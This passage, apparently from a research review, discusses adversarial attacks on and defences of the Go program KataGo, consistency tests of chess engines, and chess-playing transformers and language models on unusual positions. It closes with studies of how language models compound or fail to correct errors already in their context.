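KataGo's 99% estimate may also have been more accurate than it looks. Its value network learns to predict the results of games between two copies of KataGo, and a copy in the attacker's place might also have evaluated the ring as safe and not attacked it. This can't be the whole explanation. KataGo later improved by playing against itself from such positions, so its copies must have captured at least some of the rings. Running many such games with the June 2022 network would show how often it captures them.

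Wang and colleagues used the same pairs of positions to look for the error inside the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number per point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels had different values across the whole board when the ring was complete than when it was broken. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the June 2022 network with a later version trained on cyclic positions.

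Two further comparisons make a coincidence less likely. The channels did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an unrelated stone, but they did when the ring was complete and in no danger, though more faintly. The network had therefore retained the information that the group formed a ring, so simple feature collapse is the wrong description.

The evidence about layer 26 is only a correlation from a handful of positions. Other measurements showed that cyclic training had changed the network from about layer 21 onwards, so the error may begin before the layer where it is easiest to spot. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's estimate changed, which would be a better test of whether the channels cause the mistake.

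### Two added stones

The cyclic attack takes a whole game to set up. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for errors caused by adding one or two unimportant stones to an existing position.

The researchers used KataGo at 800 visits to judge which added stones were meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the judge's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. They then searched for combinations of added stones that left the judge's estimate about the same but changed the output of the program under test. To help the judge avoid the same mistake, they also had it consider the move that had been best before they added the stones.

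Lan and colleagues tested KataGo at 50 visits per move on positions from 19 AlphaGo Zero games. In 11 of the games, they found a position where KataGo's estimated chance of winning was wrong by at least 50 percentage points. In 13, they found one where its chosen move lowered its chance of winning by at least that much. These results are for a KataGo network from 2022 or earlier with little search.

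Three amateur players checked 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could identify every bad move by a network playing without search, but only 70% of those by programs that searched, whose mistakes were subtler. Stronger programs weren't always harder to fool. KataGo was the strongest of the four programs tested, but Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judged positions with added stones more reliably.

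Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the added stones make it look as though KataGo has just made a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Lan and colleagues' own results partly support this. They found that the programs often went wrong because they relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's policy over two move orders, one added stone caused a bad move in 58% of games, down from 84%. So part of the error seems to come from the strange move history rather than the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game into these positions.

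One objection to the pass attack is that KataGo would have won those games under the scoring people normally use. That is fair, although KataGo's settings did specify the computer rules. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large group of stones under any rules.

A wrong estimate is an error whether or not an opponent could reach the position, so that matters less when explaining why confidence stays high. But Lan and colleagues' results can't show how often KataGo would make such errors in a real game.

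### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on cyclic positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. The table shows how often a cyclic adversary beat each network after training against it. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues.

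| Network tested | Defence | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training that included cyclic positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of the same | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of the same, with newer attacks added | 75% | 56% |
| Modified KataGo, January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
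| Transformer, January 2024 | No convolutional layers | – | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat.

In December 2022, Wu began to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions. He also added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. This worked against the original adversary, which won only 5.9% of games against the May 2023 network without search and none of 400 with search. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones. It had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

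Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network by taking an early adversary that did not yet use rings and training it against that network. The adversary learned to win 91% of games at 512 visits with what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo would need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

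The researchers also trained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one of this adversary's games, in which KataGo had loosely surrounded a group in the centre by move 98. The stones inside the ring then formed a pattern that the adversary used repeatedly, perhaps because KataGo's training had left fewer patterns that worked against it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used larger, longer rings, and it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Training it and the earlier adversaries it was based on took about 9% of the computing power used to train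 KataGo.

The second defence automated this contest over nine rounds. Starting from the June 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary in each round, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it faced, usually winning over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human player who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

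Another adversary, trained against the final network without facing the intermediate ones, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection but made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of games to the June 2022 network.

Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, which is central to Wu's account of the miscount. A single transformer layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on games against itself. With enough search, it played at about the level of the best professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

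The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Its total training used several times as much computing power as the transformer's, so the result doesn't show that the transformer can be beaten with little computing power. But the transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where a lack of layers should matter less, and it became vulnerable early in training.

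### What the defences reveal about the cause

The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause, but it doesn't refute the rest of Wu's explanation, because a transformer could also learn a quick way to judge groups that works on nearly all of them but fails on large rings. Wu had said that a transformer might or might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is either training by self-play or something about deep learning in general.

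Self-play is a plausible cause because both sides have the same blind spots. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings would be unlikely to build one deliberately, so neither side learns how dangerous they are. The random weak moves in KataGo's training would almost never produce a 150-move plan. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, though Tseng and colleagues did not test it.

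The coverage view explains much of this. Large rings were rare in training, and starting a small share of training games from them was enough to defeat the original adversary. DAgger succeeded in kart racing, where the controller drifted into unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, as in the compounding-error bound. In Go, an opponent picks the unfamiliar states and can pick new ones after each repair.

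The coverage view doesn't explain why KataGo needed so many examples. A person who understands one ring can deal with others, but KataGo learned to handle particular rings and kept losing to slightly different ones. If defenders of the view call each new shape another missing situation, then no failure could count against it, as with misspelled algebra.

The representation view explains this better. If the network relies on a faulty method of judging groups, extra examples might teach it exceptions for certain rings without replacing that method. This would explain why breaking the ring changes the evaluation and why training on cyclic positions affects the same channels at layer 26. But the view is still a guess about what the network computes. The gift attack involves no ring, so it must depend on some other error. Nobody has shown that the transformer miscounts liberties in the way Wu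 described.

The two views are compatible. The rarity of rings could have allowed a faulty method to survive training, and that method could then have produced the 99% estimate. Enough examples might also eventually force the network to learn a correct method. Training an attack against a defended network already takes more computing power. Wang and colleagues roughly guessed, from the trend in their own training, that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. The original adversary needed about 2,200 to win 97% of games against the undefended network. Over the nine rounds, the attack phases used 18 times as much computing power as the defence phases, so Tseng and colleagues see finding attacks with less computing power as one route to a better defence.

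### KataGo in 2026

KataGo was still in training in 2026, and a major release that year added support for transformers. Its developers describe transformers as generally much stronger than the older networks for the same amount of computation, but Tseng and colleagues had found that their own transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with equal computation.

A stronger network isn't necessarily harder to attack, as the June 2022 network showed. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and their own transformer had far less training than KataGo's main networks, so their tests don't show whether KataGo's new transformers misjudge rings. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet, a 2024 network with both, did better than a convolutional network of similar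 size on a set of cyclic positions but still made errors on them.

Shin Jin-seo, a leading South Korean professional, reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He does not seem to have used a cyclic attack or any similar trick, so the result probably reflects KataGo's lead over the best humans in ordinary play, which also depends on the network version and the amount of search. By contrast, the expert on Wang and colleagues' team used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

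## Chess engines and language models on unusual positions

Chess can be used to compare three kinds of system, and researchers have tested all three on positions that hardly ever come up in play. Some chess engines combine tree search with a network trained by self-play, as KataGo does in Go. Some transformers are trained to copy an engine's moves and don't search. General language models have learned chess only from the games and commentary in their training text.

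### Contradictions in superhuman engines

People usually can't check whether a superhuman engine has evaluated a chess position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr therefore looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023). If an engine gives them different values, at least one value is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

One of their tests rotates or reflects the board. Pawns only move forward, but the other pieces move the same way whichever side of the board one looks from. If there are no pawns and neither king can castle (a special move that depends on the starting squares), turning the board doesn't change who is winning. Suppose the true value is $v$, and the engine gives $a$ before the rotation and $b$ after it. Then

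$$|a-b| \;\le\; |a-v| + |b-v|$$

so at least one of the engine's values is off by at least half the difference between them. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), values of 0.5 and −0.3 differ by 0.8, which means that one of them is wrong by at least 0.4.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, at 400 visits per position. They generated 200,000 pawnless positions for the rotation test and took 400,000 positions from master-level games for three other tests. In two of these, the engine's value for a position should stay about the same after its recommended move or after a forced move (the only legal one). In the third, the value for the player to move should stay the same when White and Black swap set-ups. The table shows how often the values before and after each change differed by more than a given amount.

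| Test | Leela, above 0.1 | Leela, above 0.5 | Stockfish, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 6.1% | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Playing the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Playing a forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 0.9% |

Large contradictions were rare in Leela, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%), but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to checkmate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%.

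These percentages use a second output of Leela's, the probability $d$ of a draw. If $q$ is the value, the chance of winning is

$$\frac{q + 1 - d}{2}$$

Knowing $d$ therefore distinguishes a certain draw from equal chances of winning and losing, which a value of 0 alone does not.

More search made Leela more consistent. With a single visit, which amounts to using the network alone, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 3.2% of recommended moves, compared with 0.03% at 400 visits. Further improvement was slower, and eight times as much search reduced contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of pawnless positions, while a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions found them in 0.2% to 0.5%.

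Stockfish, another superhuman engine, uses a different search method and a network that is faster but less precise than Leela's. Fluri and colleagues gave it enough search to score evenly against Leela in a match. Stockfish's larger differences in evaluation don't necessarily mean it is less consistent, because the two engines use the ends of the scale differently. Leela gives a value of 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish does so whenever it estimates that a win is likely enough.

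Stockfish's older evaluation method, based on features designed by human experts, also produced contradictions. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 6.9% of the rotation tests when it searched as much as the network version, and in 0.4% when it searched about fifty times as much. Limited search is a better explanation than missing training examples, which are unlikely to cause contradictions in hand-designed features. The engine stops searching before it reaches the end of the game, and may examine different continuations in two equivalent positions. Martin and colleagues later found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply, according to *Beyond Accuracy* by Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), a chess paper unrelated to the satellite-image study with the same short title.

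Consistency tests can miss serious errors. A Go program that misjudged a ring of stones the same way in every orientation would pass a rotation test. The tests therefore set a lower limit on how often an engine is wrong, and they can't show whether its estimates are calibrated.

### A transformer that copies moves without search

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. The network takes a position as a line of text and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. It doesn't search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

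Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in real games only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece. Researchers rarely know so precisely what a network's training data left out. The researchers then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones. The theory of behaviour cloning offers little reassurance here, because the network didn't reach these positions through its own mistakes.

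| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56% |
| Puzzles with too many pieces of one type, or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 68% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 98% | 31% |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96% | 23% |
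| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, even on boards crowded with knights. In the unfamiliar puzzles, only four moves in 1,000 were illegal. Each moved a pinned piece, which exposed the network's own king to attack.

The table shows less clearly how well the network played. A strong player will usually agree with Stockfish on a puzzle, which has only one good move, but may differ in an opening position, which has several. The researchers also counted how often the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best, but that measure is too lenient for starting positions. The network and Stockfish mostly considered about 12 moves there, and a random choice among 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time, compared with 89% for the network in Chess960. On the boards full of knights, the network agreed with Stockfish 2% of the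 time, as expected from a random choice among 50 legal moves.

Whole games give clearer evidence. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play five weakened versions of Stockfish at ordinary chess and two variants. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all.

| Game | Legal moves | Points scored |
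|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 61% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% |

The network's strength fell much more than its ability to keep to the rules. But Horde also changes the aim of the game, which the network couldn't have learned from its training data, so it isn't purely a test of unfamiliar positions. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too.

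On the chess website Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating was about 1,550 in ordinary fast chess and 1,571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, which Chess960 takes away from both players, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. However, the opponents weren't matched. The network played against people in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its ordinary fast games, and against bots in the rest.

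In positions that training had left out, the network still followed the rules but played somewhat less skillfully. Under a strict form of the coverage view, its moves there should have been arbitrary. A knight moves the same way however many other knights are on the board, so the network can combine familiar rules in an unfamiliar position. A good plan depends more on how the pieces are placed in relation to each other, and examples from ordinary games may be little help with that.

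### Language models on randomly arranged boards

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested general language models on three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions were openings that each appeared in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong players. The near-familiar positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the third set, the researchers placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, and kept only legal positions.

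They measured the quality of a move by its centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. If Stockfish's evaluation for the player is $E_{\text{before}}$ before the move and $E_{\text{after}}$ after it, the loss is

$$\min\bigl(\max(0,\;E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}),\;1000\bigr)$$

A move that turns an advantage of half a pawn into a disadvantage of two and a half pawns has a loss of 300. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. The next table shows how often the models proposed illegal moves. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and target square, while the Gemini and Claude figures are for moves in standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little.

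| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2% | 17% | 72% |

The study's set-up partly explains Claude's 72% rate. In 40% of the random positions, Claude began to reason in writing although the prompt asked for a short structured answer, and its reply reached the researchers' length limit. Excluding those replies, its rate was 54%. The newest model in the study is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The rates may not hold for later models or for longer reasoning.

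Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their best evidence that language models generalise poorly, because the rules are the same in every position. But one rule applies far more often in the random positions. A player in check, meaning that the king is under attack, must end the attack immediately, so most otherwise legal moves are forbidden. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones.

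This accounts for much of the increase. In random positions with a check, the share of illegal moves ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. Without a check, it ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%. If only 3.4% of the random positions had involved a check, GPT-5's overall rate with moderate reasoning would have been about

$$0.034 \times 21.9\% + 0.966 \times 0.9\% \approx 1.6\%$$

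instead of 12%. Unfamiliarity still seems to matter, especially for models that don't reason first. When Pleiss and colleagues left out all positions with a check, GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones.

The models also made legal moves that were terrible. In one random position, White was in check and could win by moving the king. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made a legal capture, but it had a centipawn loss of 992. Across the random positions, legal moves by the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

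Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss from about 51 to 12 centipawns in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised, partly because the loss in random positions rose from 16 to 25 times the loss in familiar ones. That ratio is a poor guide, since it grows quickly as the loss in familiar positions approaches zero. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why reasoning made illegal moves much rarer on boards that almost certainly never appeared in the training data.

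GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per random position and 3,400 per familiar one. Its processing evidently changed on the harder positions, even though the prompt didn't ask for a confidence estimate. Reply length doesn't measure confidence, but it would be worth checking whether the longest replies were also the least reliable.

### Rotated boards and imaginary kings

Hu and colleagues applied consistency tests like those for Leela to six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to evaluate 500 pairs of positions per test in centipawns, from White's point of view. For mirroring left and right and for rotating pawnless positions by 180 degrees, the two evaluations should match. For a colour swap, which exchanges the sides and the player to move, the evaluation $E$ should change sign:

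$$E(\text{swapped position}) = -E(\text{original position})$$

The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the evaluations were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, of what the rule required. Even with this generous margin, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs. On mirrored boards, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73% of pairs and DeepSeek Chat on 76%. They also compared each model's evaluations of the same position written in standard chess notation and in plain English. Across the mirroring, colour-swap and plain-English tests combined, between 13% and 41% of pairs with two ordinary scores differed by more than 300 centipawns, depending on the model.

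Ranking the models by average difference would have been misleading on the rotation test. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average, at 2,531 centipawns, mainly because it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, 352 of which were inconsistent. The other models more often declined to give a score or claimed a forced checkmate, and the average excluded those failures.

The prompt allowed a model to leave the score blank if it was uncertain, and required a blank if the position was illegal. Together, the six models left the score blank for 46% of the rotated positions, compared with 12% of the same positions before rotation. But of the 1,367 blanks for rotated positions, 1,324 came with a claim that the position was illegal or impossible. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

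These replies only partly fit the incentive view. The models declined more often when the input was strange, which they would not have done if they simply answered everything. But the reason they gave was mostly a false statement about the board rather than uncertainty about the position's value. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models misread the text of the rotated positions, in which White's king was usually at Black's end of the board. This is close to the representation view, since the models seem to have represented an unfamiliar arrangement as a familiar kind of illegal one. However, nobody examined their activations. The positions were also odd before rotation, because the researchers made them by removing all the pawns from randomly played games.

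The models weren't simply strict about legality. When Hu and colleagues gave them 500 boards that really were illegal, Gemini rejected 96%, but DeepSeek evaluated more than half as if they were legal. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a model understands the rules, because a model that rejected every unusual board would score 100%.

False claims of forced checkmate most closely resemble the confident errors reported in other experiments. The prompt reserved scores of about ±30,000 for a forced mate. In positions with one legal move, Gemini gave a score in this range in 297 of its 437 numerical answers, and GPT-5.1 did so in 2 of 497. Stockfish had found no forced mate in any of these positions at a moderate search depth, but a deeper search later found mates in some of them, so a few of the claims may have been right. Gemini was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering,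 but the models differed in many other ways, so this can't show that reasoning caused the claims.

### Comparing engines with language models

Pleiss and colleagues also ran Leela on their positions and scored it by the same measure as the language models. With two seconds per move, Leela's average loss was between 4 and 54 centipawns in the three sets, far below that of most of the language models. It made no illegal moves, because its program works out which moves are legal and lets the network choose only among those, so this isn't evidence that the network had learned the rules better. A language model has to reconstruct the board from text and write out a move. Pleiss and colleagues propose giving language models the list of legal moves as well, which would make it possible to measure how well they choose moves separately from how well they follow the rules.

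The copying transformer is a better comparison for legality because, like Gemini 3 Flash, it could choose illegal moves. It chose them in 10% of the positions full of knights, while Gemini 3 Flash chose them in 52% of the random positions. But the test boards differed, and the transformer had trained on hundreds of millions of positions in the same text format. Its lower rate may reflect that training more than any difference in how the two systems generalise.

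Leela's search and a language model's written reasoning both use extra computation, and both reduced errors. Search applies exact rules at every step and evaluates thousands of real positions. Written reasoning depends on the model to keep track of the board, and if the model puts a king on the wrong square, the mistake stays in the text it continues from. An eightfold increase in visits is therefore not comparable to a fivefold increase in tokens.

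The studies also define "unusual" differently. Mészáros and colleagues could remove positions from the training data, but Pleiss and colleagues had to estimate familiarity from a database because companies don't publish what their models trained on. Random boards differ from openings in the number of pieces, legal moves and immediate threats, and may simply be harder for any player. Pleiss and colleagues had no human results on the same boards for comparison.

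Leela's value comes from a network trained to predict game results, so one can compare it with actual results. A language model's "+200" is generated text, like the stated confidence discussed earlier. Centipawns also aren't probabilities. An increase from −200 to 200 turns a likely loss into a likely win, but an equal increase from 200 to 600 only makes a likely win more likely.

These studies measure how often language models make errors, not how confident the models were. Pleiss and colleagues asked for a move and a short justification, and Hu and colleagues asked for a score. Mészáros and colleagues had a probability for every move but mainly reported the most probable one. They could test for confident errors with their existing network by checking whether the probability of its chosen move drops on boards where it no longer agrees with Stockfish.

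## Whether language models recover from errors already in their context

Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Text containing such mistakes is unusual input for a model trained on edited text, because people usually delete the errors they notice while writing, and published text seldom shows a mistake followed by its correction.

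The compounding-error bound allows one error to lead to many, and in the experiments with corrupted grammar strings, models imitated errors in the preceding text. Later experiments tested whether models also imitate mistakes in their own answers, and whether they can learn to recover from them.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is easy. A dictionary in the prompt gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up the word's value, adds it to a running total and writes the new total without showing any working.

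All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. If accuracy on each turn were a constant $p$, the chance of getting $t$ turns right in a row would be $p^t$, which falls to 50% at

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$, that is 69 turns. But accuracy declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had changed the total by the right amount, so an old mistake carried forward didn't count as a new one.

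The decline could come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with totals of their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier totals were correct, any decline had to come from length. Accuracy fell further when they raised the share of wrong totals without changing the length. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

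Larger models handled long histories better. Given a correct history, the largest ones tested without reasoning, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100. But wrong totals in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Wrong totals in the history also act as examples, and larger models are better at continuing the patterns in their prompts. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the models also became less confident.

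Evidence from agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, is looser. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated households. They acknowledge that wrong steps are hard to identify in such tasks.

An agent might keep repeating a failed command because it misunderstood the error message, or simply because the command is in its context and it copies it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) distinguishes these two causes. A clearer message could help with a misunderstanding, but copying would continue until someone removed the command from the context or stopped the model from writing it again.

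### Reasoning before each answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before answering. Accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn got a fairly fresh start. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which suggests the models avoided the influence of the bad history without necessarily noticing it was wrong.

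Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect, and they still made more mistakes after a faulty history. But their earlier reasoning had to stay in the conversation, because they stopped reasoning without it. The Gemma3 and Qwen3 tests therefore differed in the models' context as well as their training.

Another result suggests that the visible history affects how long a model can sustain the task. When the researchers showed a Gemma3 model only the last few turns, it lasted longer without any reasoning. Removing earlier turns works for a running total, which depends only on the latest total and the new word, but many tasks require information from much earlier.

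Asking the models to recheck their previous total before each addition helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of space because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Errors that persist and errors that multiply

Keeping a running total requires looking up a value, adding it and carrying the result forward. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, models did both almost perfectly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored several abilities within the same run. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in each of 20 runs. It had to number each record, add two integers and flag any record whose code had appeared before.

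The numbering was correct in all 8,000 steps, and accuracy at addition showed no clear decline. But errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. They also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history. This suggests that performance may decline even without self-conditioning, although the comparison included only five late errors on each of the two computers that ran the test.

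Serval then planted an error around step 100 by adding 10 to one of the model's record numbers. In all 20 runs, the number was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model had kept correctly adding one to the wrong number, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would count these later steps as correct. An error can therefore persist without causing new ones, so a model that shows no self-conditioning may still never repair its mistakes.

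When each later message began with the correct number, the model recovered within two steps in every run. In a harder test, Serval placed irrelevant text before every message, and the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs. When the correct number followed the irrelevant text each time, the numbering never failed. A single reminder after the first mistake led to lasting recovery in only 4 of 15 runs.

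The experimenter supplied the correct numbers, so these results show that the model can use a correction but not that it can find one. They also come from a single small model. Since the rules ask for a count of records, continuing from the previous number is a reasonable shortcut, though it preserves mistakes.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model might leave a mistake in place because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't act on what it could recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing identical errors in two positions. In one, the error is in an answer that the model appears to have written itself, and the model continues from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model then reaches the right answer, the blind spot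 is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A blind spot of zero means the model does equally well in both positions, and 100% means it never recovers from errors in its own answer. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. The table gives average accuracies on the three sets of questions and the blind spot calculated from them.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Blind spot | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
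|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as which letter follows A | 91% | 50% | 45% | 96% |
| School mathematics with inserted mistakes | 88% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| Mathematics with mistakes that language models had made | 62% | 20% | 68% | 50% |

The last column shows the results when Tsui added only the word "Wait" after the mistake. The blind spot shrank by 89% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors, but usually didn't without an added word.

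Part of the gap may come from the form of the conversation. After a complete answer, the model is most likely to stop, while a user's message always calls for a reply. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Planted errors also make the problem look larger than it is with real errors. A model that would never produce the answer 3 for 1 + 1 can easily correct it when a user gives it. When Tsui put real errors made by three small models in a user's message, the models corrected only about 4% to 11% of them. Most of the other errors may have been beyond the models' ability, so a blind spot of 64.5% does not mean that models could fix most of their own mistakes.

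Tsui also found signs of the difference inside the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an error on the school mathematics questions produced different activations depending on whether it was in the user's message or the model's own answer. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations at one layer while the model processed an error in its own answer. The share of right answers rose from 2% to as much as 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

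### Why post-training data may be responsible

Tsui blames the examples that developers use after pretraining to teach models to answer questions. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, and synthetic examples tend to be polished too. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hmm". In each of five common datasets for non-reasoning models, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. Two large collections of text from reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Reasoning texts are much longer, which explains some of the difference, though hardly all of it.

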